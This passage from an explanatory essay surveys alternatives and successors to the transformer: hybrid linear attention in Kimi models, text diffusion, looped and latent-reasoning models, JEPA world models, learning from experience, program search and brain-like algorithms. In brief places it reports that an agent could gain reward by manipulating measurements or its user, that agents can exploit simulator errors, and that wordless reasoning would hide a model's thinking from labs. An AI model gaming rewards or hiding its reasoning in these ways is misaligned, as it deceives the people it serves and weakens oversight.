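In a hybrid with attention in only 20 of the 80 layers, the store shrinks to 82 GB, because the other layers' memory has a fixed size. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that each head in Kimi K3's linear-attention layers replaces the growing store with one table of 128 by 128 numbers. If each of the other 60 layers in the example had 64 such heads, their tables would take up 126 MB in total, however long the text was.

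Unlike linear attention, state-space layers such as Mamba came from equations that engineers use to describe how a system's hidden state changes over time. But in 2024 Albert Gu and Tri Dao proved that state-space models and a form of attention are two ways of describing the same computation, as Dubach notes.

The simplest linear attention only ever adds to its table, so it can't correct old information. Suppose a text gives a door code as 3 and later changes it to 5. If both statements produce the same key, a query for the code returns 3 + 5 = 8. The "delta rule" fixes this by first looking up what the table already returns for the key, and then adding only the difference:

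$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,(v_t-S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

Here *S* is the table, *k* and *v* are the new key and value, and β sets how strongly to correct. Suppose β is 1, the key has length 1, and the new value is 5. If the table returns 3 for that key, the update adds the difference of 2, and the next query with the same key returns 5. Kimi Delta Attention, the version in Kimi K3, also makes old entries fade, at a separate rate for each of the key's 128 dimensions.

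### The largest fair comparison

In *Kimi Linear*, a study at Moonshot, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared this design with full attention. They trained models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One model used full attention in every layer, while Kimi Linear used it in one layer out of four.

| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
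|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| RULER (retrieval from long texts) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Frames (questions across several documents) | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The hybrid was clearly at least as good as full attention overall, although the abstract's claim that it won on every task isn't quite true. Full attention also needed about 1.16 times as much computation to reach the same loss, even though the team had tuned the training settings only for full attention.

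The main gain is in writing speed. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) reports that with a million tokens in its context, Kimi Linear takes 1.84 milliseconds per new token, against 11.48 for full attention. Part of this gain comes from storing less, which lets one machine serve more users at once. The two designs are about equally fast at reading in a text of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. People who ask a chatbot short questions would hardly notice the difference, but a company that runs agents for days would save a great deal.

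The team also varied the mix of layers in smaller models and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The best design in this test still used full attention in one layer out of four, and its perplexity was 5.65. Perplexity rose to 5.70 with one full-attention layer in eight and to 5.82 with one in sixteen, which is worse than the 5.77 for full attention in every layer.

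Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 is essentially Kimi Linear made 58 times larger. Nobody has trained a matching full-attention model of that size, so K3's overall gain in efficiency doesn't show how much the new attention contributed. Kimi acknowledges that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at launch. K3 shows that a hybrid can get close to the frontier, but the best evidence that hybrids beat full attention comes from models with 48 billion parameters.

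### What a fixed memory loses

A table of 128 by 128 numbers has 16,384 entries, as many as one attention head's keys and values for 64 tokens. The table can return each value exactly if the keys are all at right angles to one another, but 128 dimensions allow at most 128 such keys. With more, the stored values start to interfere. A model can still do well if it stores only what matters, but it has to select what to store before the question arrives. It can therefore lose details, much as someone who has read a long contract once can explain what it is about without remembering the reference number in clause 47.

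Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness with very small models without full attention. The models had to reverse a string of random tokens, look up values by their keys, and track 64 separate stacks, in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Kimi Delta Attention did best of the three fixed-memory designs, and Mamba-2 failed every task. *Kimi Linear* still calls retrieval from long texts the main bottleneck for pure linear attention, which is why the complete model keeps some full-attention layers.

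Those layers may not always be enough. The Chinese company MiniMax released a large hybrid model in January 2025 with seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, then returned to full attention in its M2 model later that year. Its engineers reported that hybrids had matched full attention on ordinary benchmarks, but that larger hybrids were worse at multi-step reasoning. Benchmark averages, including those in the table above, may therefore miss this kind of weakness.

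Theorists have also tried to prove that the amount of computation attention requires is unavoidable. Dubach cites Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues, who proved that the time needed to compute attention must grow with the square of the text's length, and Josh Alman and Hantao Yu, who proved that no faster alternative can do certain tasks. Both results assume unproved conjectures about how hard certain problems are. The usual one is the strong exponential time hypothesis, which implies a weaker claim, the exponential time hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the weaker claim. If one of these is correct, the strong hypothesis is also false, and the theorems would have to rely on another conjecture. Even if the theorems hold, they don't rule out hybrids, which keep some layers that compare every pair of tokens.

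### Cheaper attention as a rival

Developers can also save memory or computation without giving up attention. One method stores a compressed vector for each token instead of separate keys and values for every head. Another, sparse attention, stores all the tokens but uses only some of them for each query. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same 69 linear-attention layers as K3, but in the other 24 a small learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. K3.1 Pro therefore has no full attention in the strict sense, where each position draws on all earlier ones.

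Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, lists how much memory each open-weight model needs per token, from which the totals for a million tokens follow.

| Model | Layers whose memory grows with the text | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 80 of 80 | 328 GB |
| The example as a hybrid | 20 of 80 | 82 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | 28 GB |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 of 60 | 12 GB |
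| DeepSeek V4 (largest version) | 61 of 61 | 10 GB |

(The count for NVIDIA's model leaves out layers that don't move information between tokens.)

DeepSeek's model needs the least memory of the five, although it has no linear-attention or state-space layers, because it compresses what its attention layers store. So saving memory is a good reason to change attention but a weaker reason to replace it, and the two approaches could compete for years.

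The gallery covers 23 models released between the start of October and 23 November 2026. Only two use full attention in every layer. In nine, including Meta's 816-billion-parameter model, most layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens, which keeps their memory small. Six select or compress the information that attention uses, and the other six are hybrids with linear-attention, state-space or short-convolution layers. (A short convolution mixes each token with a few neighbours.) Moonshot, NVIDIA and Alibaba have adopted fixed-memory layers in major models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not made the architectures of their leading models public.

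### Writing many tokens at once

An LLM normally needs one pass through the network for each token it writes. A text-diffusion model can write several per pass. During training, the developer hides a random share of the tokens in a text, from a few to nearly all, and the network learns to fill them in from the context on both sides. To write, the model starts with a block of blanks and predicts all the tokens at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, blanks the rest and predicts those again.

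If the model fills a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes, it writes eight tokens per pass on average. But each pass processes the whole block, so in the simplest version the model does 32 times as much arithmetic as one that writes each token once. This matters little when one person is using the chip, because the chip then spends most of its time fetching weights from memory and has spare capacity for arithmetic. A busy server that handles many users together has much less spare capacity, so the speed advantage shrinks or disappears.

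Guessing tokens at the same time also causes mistakes. Suppose the next two words could equally well be "Los Angeles" or "San Francisco". A model that picks each word separately will write "Los Francisco" or "San Angeles" half the time. It can avoid this by filling in one word first and then choosing the other to match, but this takes another pass. Text diffusion is therefore most useful when the context makes the words of an answer fairly predictable, as it often does when a programmer asks for small changes to existing code.

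The results so far are good but not decisive. Dubach reports that LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, matched Meta's Llama 3 of the same size and beat GPT-4o at completing poems backwards. GPT-4o was much better at completing them forwards. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion wrote 1,479 tokens a second in 2025. By Google's own figures, it was about level with the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at programming, but scored 40% on hard science questions, compared with Flash-Lite's 57%. None of these comparisons used the same training data for both models, so they don't isolate the effect of diffusion.

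In late 2025 Ant Group built a diffusion language model with 100 billion parameters by converting an ordinary LLM. The conversion kept most of what the original model had learned, so a laboratory could switch to the diffusion objective without training a new model from scratch. Google has since released DiffusionGemma, but no leading laboratory has announced a flagship model that generates text by diffusion.

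The shortage of human text may eventually give developers a stronger reason than speed to use diffusion models. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found in 2025 that diffusion models can learn from many more repetitions of the same text than ordinary LLMs can, because each repetition hides different words. With limited data and plenty of computation, the diffusion models performed better. Developers will face those conditions if they run out of new text around 2030, as Epoch AI's estimate suggests.

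Ordinary LLMs can also produce several tokens at a time. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones that are acceptable. This can leave the quality of the large model's writing unchanged. Several models in Raschka's gallery include such a draft model, and in at least one family it uses diffusion. This is typical of how LLMs absorb rival methods, because a next-token predictor still determines which of the drafted tokens are kept.

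### More thought per token

A network can also do more processing without producing more text. A looped model sends its internal vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding parameters, though every extra pass takes computation.

Looped models, which run some of their layers more than once, have moved from research papers into products within about a year. The largest in the gallery is GLM-5.4, from November 2026, with about 750 billion parameters. It runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token makes 106 layer passes. Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle 12 layers three times, and NVIDIA released a looped model with 4 billion parameters in October.

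The gains from looping seem to run out quickly. Raschka reports in *looped depth sharing* that the developers of the small model Nanbeige 4.2 found two passes to be the best trade-off. Further passes hardly reduced the loss and made training slower and more expensive. Even with two passes, the model retained only about 75% of a standard architecture's token efficiency. ByteDance reported better results in 2025 with Ouro, which used four passes. Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on several tests, though those models had different training data. ByteDance's experiments also suggested that looping helps a model combine facts but not store more of them.

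Looped models still write out their reasoning. A more radical idea is to let the model reason in "continuous thoughts", which are vectors that are never converted into tokens. An LLM normally turns its final vector into one token, which discards a lot of information. A token from Kimi K3.1 Pro's vocabulary of 163,840 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536. Shibo Hao, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta avoided this loss with a 2024 method called Coconut, which feeds the final vector straight back into the model as the next input.

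Coconut was tested on GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. On logic puzzles that require searching through many possible paths, the model solved 97% with Coconut and 77.5% with written reasoning. On school mathematics, it solved only 34% with Coconut, against 43% with written reasoning, though Coconut used a third as many steps. A vector may be able to keep several possible paths open, whereas a written sentence commits the model to one, which seems to help with arithmetic.

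Training is the main obstacle to having models reason in internal vectors instead of text. Models can learn written reasoning by imitating examples, but text contains no examples of good internal vectors. Meta's researchers had to start from written reasoning and replace it with vectors one step at a time. Each vector also depends on the one before, so training has to produce them in sequence, which gives up the parallel processing that made transformers successful. Reinforcement learning is also harder, because the grader needs different attempts to compare. Picking tokens at random produces those differences, but the same input always leads to the same vector unless developers add randomness another way.

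These are engineering problems, and twenty years is a long time to solve them. But wordless reasoning has to outperform written reasoning, which people can check and which improves whenever the underlying model does. No leading laboratory has announced a main model that reasons without words, and laboratories have a reason to hold back, because they could no longer read the model's reasoning.

### Memory that lasts

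The delta rule in Kimi K3 can also be interpreted as a form of learning. Adding the difference between the right value and the one the table returned is the same as taking one step of gradient descent on the squared error. *Kimi Linear* lists many fixed-memory designs in this way, as rules for learning while the model runs. In that narrow sense, K3 already learns from every token it processes, but what it learns is lost when the conversation ends.

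Saving these tables between conversations would be easy, since in the 80-layer example they take up 126 MB per user, about as much as a short video. But they hold far too little information for an assistant to learn a job from them.

One way to store more is to replace the table with a small neural network. Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed at the end of 2024, has a memory network whose weights change as it reads. The weights change more when the network predicts new information badly, so surprising passages leave a stronger trace. Older passages gradually fade. The researchers used it on texts of more than two million tokens, but their largest models had only 760 million parameters. Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from the same group, updates different parts of a model at different rates. Some parts change with almost every token and others only rarely, so that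 information could pass from a fast-changing part to a slow one and stay there. Its test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters and did somewhat better than transformers of similar size.

A third method, test-time training, trains some of an ordinary model's weights on the text it is reading. In late 2025, researchers at Stanford, NVIDIA and elsewhere tried this with a 3-billion-parameter model. As the text got longer, the model's predictions improved about as much as those of a full-attention transformer, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast as the transformer. But full attention was far better at finding a single detail in a long text. Test-time training compresses the text into the weights, so it loses exact wording, much as a fixed-size table does.

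None of these methods has yet been shown to make a model steadily better at a job over months, which is what critics of frozen models ask for. They were mostly tested on long documents, and none of the 23 recent models in Raschka's gallery is listed as using them. If each person's copy learned different things, a company could no longer serve thousands of people at once with one set of weights. Safety tests would also go out of date as the model changed. Small personal memories attached to shared weights would ease the first problem, and they look like the most plausible route to continual learning within an LLM.

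### How much of the transformer is left?

Some of the transformer's inventors doubt that it is the final design. Lukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced it and later worked at OpenAI, is unsure whether transformers can generalise as people do. But he uses OpenAI's coding agent every day and says his research has become ten times as productive, according to Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. Llion Jones, another co-author and a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, said in 2025 that he was "absolutely sick" of transformers and that competition had made researchers too cautious to look for alternatives. Dubach reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told students he would bet that another architecture will improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Jones has a commercial interest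 in alternatives, but Altman's company depends on the present design.

The transformer may be disappearing without the kind of new invention that all three seem to have in mind. The table compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with the design that Vaswani and colleagues published.

| Part of the 2017 transformer | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| Separate halves for reading and writing | One stack of layers |
| Full attention in every layer | Linear attention in 69 layers, attention to selected tokens in 24 |
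| Signals that mark each token's position | None; the linear-attention layers keep track of order |
| One feed-forward network per layer, used for every token | 16 of 896 experts per token, plus two shared ones, in nearly every layer |
| Each layer's output added to a running total | Learned weights also choose among the outputs of earlier blocks |
| Predicts the next token | Kept |
| Learns by gradient descent | Kept |

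Most of the architecture has changed in nine years, though no single step seemed revolutionary. Moonshot made the latest change without starting again, by converting the 24 attention layers in K3's trained weights and training the model further. If developers can convert a finished model one part at a time, a better design can replace the transformer gradually, without having to compete with it as a separate model.

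Some parts of the transformer are harder to remove than others. Exact recall seems to need some way of looking up individual tokens, and every successful large hybrid has kept one. K3 also uses a form of attention in a new place, to choose among earlier blocks. The starting estimate of a 15% to 30% chance that the transformer will still lead in 2045 should therefore fall if "transformer" means a model with full attention in most of its layers, which is already rare among new open-weight models. It should rise if the term covers any model that uses attention somewhere to look up earlier tokens.

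Developers could gradually replace the training objective in the same way. In the 2030s, they might replace the last attention layers in one model, switch from next-token prediction to diffusion in another, and keep updating some weights after release in a third. Together, these changes would amount to a paradigm shift, and the leading system of 2045 would have little in common with today's beyond gradient descent.

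## Which systems would rest on a different way of learning?

Some researchers want to start again with a different training task or learning principle instead of rebuilding the language model piece by piece. Their designs often resemble LLMs more than the public debate suggests, because most still train a neural network by gradient descent and change only the training task. The main exceptions are program search, brain-like algorithms and brain emulation.

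### Predicting representations instead of pixels

An LLM can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model that predicts pixels also has to guess details such as the position of each leaf on a tree, which are unpredictable and rarely matter for planning.

In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to avoid this. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor then guesses the embedding of a hidden part of the video, or of the next frame, so the encoder is free to leave out the leaves. If *f* is the encoder, *g* the predictor, *x<sub>t</sub>* the picture at time *t* and *a<sub>t</sub>* the action taken then, training reduces

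$$\left\|\,g\big(f(x_t),a_t\big)-f(x_{t+1})\,\right\|^2$$

A JEPA can bring this error to zero without learning anything about the pictures, if the encoder gives every picture the same embedding and the predictor always outputs that embedding. Researchers call this failure collapse. LLMs don't have this problem because their targets come from the text, whereas a JEPA produces its own.

The older safeguard uses a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. The copy's weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, and gradient descent never adjusts them directly. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which works in practice, although theorists don't fully understand why.

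A newer safeguard adds a penalty unless the embeddings of many different inputs form a round cloud, with a bell-curve distribution of the same width in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) check this in *LeJEPA* by projecting the cloud onto random lines and testing whether the points on each line follow a bell curve. A collapsed encoder fails because all its points land on the same spot. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used the penalty in *LeWorldModel* to train a small world model from raw video on one graphics chip in a few hours. But Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the round cloud is too strict a target. They matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

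To act, a robot encodes its current camera picture and a picture of the goal. A planner draws hundreds of random action sequences, and the predictor estimates the embedding each would produce. The planner keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them and repeats the process. The robot carries out only the first action, then takes a new picture and plans again.

V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. In two laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and moved a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. A rival model trained to imitate human operators succeeded in 15% and 10%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with 4 minutes for a model that generated video, even though V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidate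 actions. But Assran and colleagues had to give it two intermediate pictures as well as the final goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked.

### Does it scale?

The largest JEPA predictor so far has 8 billion parameters. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of many sizes on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and the error fell predictably as computation grew. New abilities also appeared in order of difficulty. Moving the arm to a target took about 10<sup>20</sup> operations of training, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10<sup>22</sup>.

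They compared the largest model with π<sub>0.5</sub>, a robot controller built on a pretrained vision-language model, on a real robot arm.

| Task | RoboJEPA (8 billion parameters) | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 0% |
| Pick up and place an object | 27% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal and π<sub>0.5</sub> a written instruction. The word "lift" was also rare in the data used to fine-tune π<sub>0.5</sub>. RoboJEPA's 27% is lower than V-JEPA 2's results on a similar task, but RoboJEPA was not given intermediate pictures.

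The scaling curve also shows that the largest JEPA models have learned nearly all they can from this data and training method. With the published constants for the real-robot test, the error at the largest amount of computation is about 0.223, of which 0.218 is a floor that more computation can't remove. The recordings include only 6,692 hours of robot actions, about nine months of continuous work by one robot. A better training method can lower the floor, as longer practice predictions did in the same study, but JEPA will probably need far more robot data before it can scale as language models have.

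LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. Its backers include NVIDIA, Samsung and Toyota Ventures. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September the company was still in a "research and building phase" and not discussing product plans.

JEPA looks more likely to join language models than to replace them. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists two robot systems that combine JEPA-style prediction with pretrained language or vision-language models, although its own default design uses no such model. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), Hu, He and colleagues changed how a JEPA scores its plans so that a user can type an instruction instead of supplying a picture of the goal. Their robot arm completed 94 of 100 trials from typed instructions and 85 from goal pictures,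 compared with 60 from goal pictures using the scoring method of earlier JEPAs.

V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA are transformers trained by gradient descent, so even if this version of LeCun's approach fully succeeded, it would count as an evolution of current methods.

If JEPAs are on course to lead AI in the 2040s, then by the early 2030s one should be able to do several hours of unfamiliar housework from a single spoken request, and do it better than a language-based controller trained on the same recordings. That would show only that JEPAs lead in robotics. To lead AI as a whole, they would also have to beat LLMs at a task that doesn't involve physically handling objects, such as running a supply chain.

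### Generated worlds, and the argument over a name

Other developers train models to generate the future in full, as video or a 3D scene. They call the result a world model. LeCun uses the same term for whatever lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions, and many others use it for quite different things. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with making the term popular. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs, calls it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

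World Labs' product, Marble, turns a prompt into a consistent 3D scene. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates a world that a user can walk around in for a few minutes, and Google opened it to some American subscribers in January 2026. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese article on the race to build world models, describes Marble as essentially a 3D video generator and Genie 3 as a video-game simulator. Under its stricter definition, a true world model sits inside an agent and helps it choose what to do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell worries that people will use the label "world model" for everything that separates present AI from AGI.

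The dispute is mostly about how a network is used, since the same one can both generate a world for people and help an agent plan. Dreamer 4, also from Google DeepMind, does both. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its training in three stages. The network first learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft to predict what the player would see next. It then learned to imitate the recorded actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its play by reinforcement learning inside games it generated, without playing the real one.

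Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in under 1% of attempts, so the result shows only that the method can work. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes how Dreamer 4's predecessor learned to find diamonds without human recordings. But the learning took up to 100 million steps in the real game, or about 58 days at normal speed, whereas experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes.

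Learning in imagination suits robots because imagined accidents do no damage. But errors accumulate in a generated world, and an agent trained there can learn to exploit them. If the simulator sometimes lets a cup pass through a shelf, the agent may come to rely on that error. Hafner and colleagues note that models like Genie 3 still have difficulty simulating the exact physics of objects.

LeCun and Danijar Hafner, who leads the Dreamer project, also disagree about how much of the world to model. LeCun thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort. In 蒋's article, Hafner replies that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in a compressed space, which makes the two designs more alike than they sound. Randall Balestriero, LeCun's co-author, concedes that nobody yet knows how to tell whether an abstraction has kept the information needed for planning.

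World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, according to siliconsandstudio's *TECH-EXTRA*. heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that the Genie team is mainly interested in robotics and simulating disasters. Google DeepMind has also put SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini models, into worlds generated by Genie 3. The most natural role for a generated world seems to be as a place where an agent that contains a language model can practise. If an agent learned a manual trade entirely in generated worlds and then did it reliably in real buildings, that would be a sign that world models could lead without language models.

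### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI trained on human data will struggle to go far beyond what people know. They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from the environment instead of human opinion.

Their best evidence is AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017. It began with the rules of chess and random weights. For each position, the network gives every move *a* a probability *p<sub>a</sub>* and estimates the final result, *v*. A search then explores the more promising lines and produces better probabilities, π*<sub>a</sub>*. When the game ends with result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), training reduces

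$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The first term trains the network to evaluate positions and the second trains it to imitate the search. A better network then makes the next search better, and so on. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, after about four hours of training. In a later 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

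AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This suggests that human examples can hold a system back. But the result didn't carry over to StarCraft II, where AlphaStar began by imitating human players and did much worse without their games.

Board games have exact rules, are easy to simulate and end with an undisputed score. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in training. A company that tested one business decision a day would need 120,000 years to collect as many results, or 12 years if it ran 10,000 tests at once. Defining the reward is a bigger problem. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could ask for better fitness, and a second network would learn which measurements to reward, such as heart rate and sleep, and adjust that choice based on the user's feedback. Steven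 Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, replied that this leaves the main problem unsolved, because a capable agent could get more reward by manipulating the measurements or the user.

Continual training also faces a technical obstacle. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks trained by ordinary gradient descent on one task after another gradually lose their ability to learn. On a long series of image tasks, accuracy fell from as high as 89% on early tasks to 77% on the 2,000th. They largely prevented this decline by continually resetting a few little-used units to fresh random values. This repair is small enough to count as an evolution of current methods, but the decline shows that a network can't keep training indefinitely in the standard way.

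Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that reportedly raised about $1.1 billion in 2026. He wants to build systems that discover knowledge without human data. LLM developers have adopted much of this idea. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained language model for correct answers, without giving it any human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

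Language models therefore already learn from experience, and the question Silver leaves open is whether it is still worth starting from human text. An agent can get a rough knowledge of chemistry or law from text with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to discover it. If a system that started with no human text outperformed LLM-based agents at designing chips or running a chemistry laboratory, that would be strong evidence that Silver is right. If his approach is on course to lead, this should happen in at least one such field by the early 2030s.

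### Searching for programs

Ndea, founded in 2025 by François Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop, is trying to build AI that learns by writing programs. In program search, a system learns from examples by finding a short program that reproduces them. A few examples can be enough, because a wrong program is unlikely to match them all. If it has a one in a thousand chance of matching each example, it has a one in a billion chance of matching three.

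Finding the program is the hard part. With 50 building blocks to choose from at each of 10 steps, there are about 10<sup>17</sup> programs. A computer that tested a million a second would need 3,100 years to try them all. Gradient descent doesn't help, because changing one symbol can break a program completely without giving any hint of a better change. Chollet wants a neural network to suggest the likely next steps. If it could narrow the 50 options to 3 at each step, 59,049 programs would be left, and the search would take less than a tenth of a second.

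Language models are good at making these suggestions. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and kept the ones that fitted the examples. This solved half of a public set of puzzles, compared with fewer than one in ten when GPT-4o answered directly. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

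In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus called for broader hybrid systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and internal models of how things work. The best evidence of how such a combination performs comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, trained a network to propose proof steps in Lean, searched through the possible steps much as AlphaZero does, and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

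A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google earned gold-medal scores with proofs in ordinary prose, within the contest's time limit and without a proof checker. LLMs used Lean again for the prize problems of 2026, but to check their work. The symbolic part remains, but the ideas now come from the language model, which makes it seem less likely that a symbolic system will take the lead.

Program search could still replace more of the LLM if it turned out to learn much more efficiently. Ndea would be on course to achieve this if, by the early 2030s, it had a system that learned new scientific or practical skills from a handful of examples and stored them as reusable programs, all with perhaps a thousandth of an LLM's computation. Neural networks would probably still handle perception, since nobody has found a short program that can recognise a cat in an image.

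### Byrnes's different algorithm

Byrnes expects a much sharper break. In the first part of *Foom & Doom* (2025; "foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superhuman AI), he argues that the human brain contains a fairly simple, still undiscovered learning algorithm that is far more powerful than the one behind LLMs. People evolved to live in small bands, yet with the same kind of brain they later invented farming, mathematics and spacecraft without any examples to learn from.

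In Byrnes's picture, most of the brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing very little and keeps learning throughout life. Older regions such as the hypothalamus provide the rewards, including hunger, pain and social feelings. The brain builds a model of the world, uses it to consider possible thoughts and actions, and favours those it expects to be rewarding. Byrnes describes this as a form of model-based reinforcement learning, so parts of it resemble Dreamer. But he thinks that the learning algorithm is different and that nobody has written it down.

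Such a system might need surprisingly little hardware. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain. Over the first 20 years of life, that comes to

$$10^{15}\times 6.3\times10^{8}\text{ seconds}\approx 6\times10^{23}\text{ operations}$$

Pretraining A.X K2 took about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, nearly three times as many. If Byrnes is right, many companies already own enough chips to train a human-level mind and lack only the algorithm. He also expects very little warning. He guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of further research.

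One reply is that learning algorithms usually develop in stages. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already useful. If so, investors would notice the earlier system, and LLM developers would copy what they could. Byrnes answers that the early versions may look useless. They might already exist in obscure papers, as neural networks did for decades before they were commercially useful.

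Another reply is that the brain's efficiency may come from many specialised circuits and a carefully timed programme of development, rather than from one simple algorithm. If so, engineers would have to rediscover all of this evolved design. The genome can't hold much knowledge, but it has plenty of room for a complicated design. The LLM proofs of 2026 also weaken Byrnes's case that language models can't do original thinking.

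I find the claim that a better algorithm exists more convincing than the claim that it will arrive without warning. The brain is a working example of such an algorithm, but whether an artificial version would come with warning depends on details that nobody has seen. The prediction that it will arrive without warning also makes Byrnes's theory hard to test, since a lack of visible progress is roughly what he predicts.

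An early sign of a different way of learning might come from BabyLM, a contest that limits entrants' training data to about 100 million words or less, roughly as much language as a child encounters. If a system trained on that much language, perhaps with some video, could sensibly discuss an unfamiliar technical subject, that would suggest someone had found a much better learning method. A brain-like system of this kind would replace language models as the core of AI, though it might still use one, as people do.

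### Chips that spike

Neuromorphic hardware imitates how the brain computes, and people can build it without knowing the brain's learning algorithm. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs and sends a brief pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. It uses very little energy between spikes.

The thresholds make training harder. If a tiny change to a weight doesn't push the neuron across its threshold, the output stays the same and gradient descent gets no information. Engineers usually solve this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training, so many spiking networks still learn by gradient descent.

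Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses up to 2,600 watts. At that rate, a machine with as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, would use about 190 kilowatts, while the brain uses roughly 20 watts. The chips are still promising for small devices. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and estimated that it would run up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small graphics chip, using half the energy.

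That experiment also suggests that neuromorphic hardware will most likely be used to run descendants of language models on less energy. To change how these systems learn, it would need a method of learning from spikes that outperformed gradient descent at scale. The result to watch for by the early 2030s would be a spiking system trained from scratch to the level of a leading LLM with a hundredth of the energy.

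### Scanning a brain

Brain emulation would copy a brain, so researchers would not need to work out its learning algorithm first. They would cut the brain into very thin slices, image every slice, trace the connections between neurons and simulate the resulting network.

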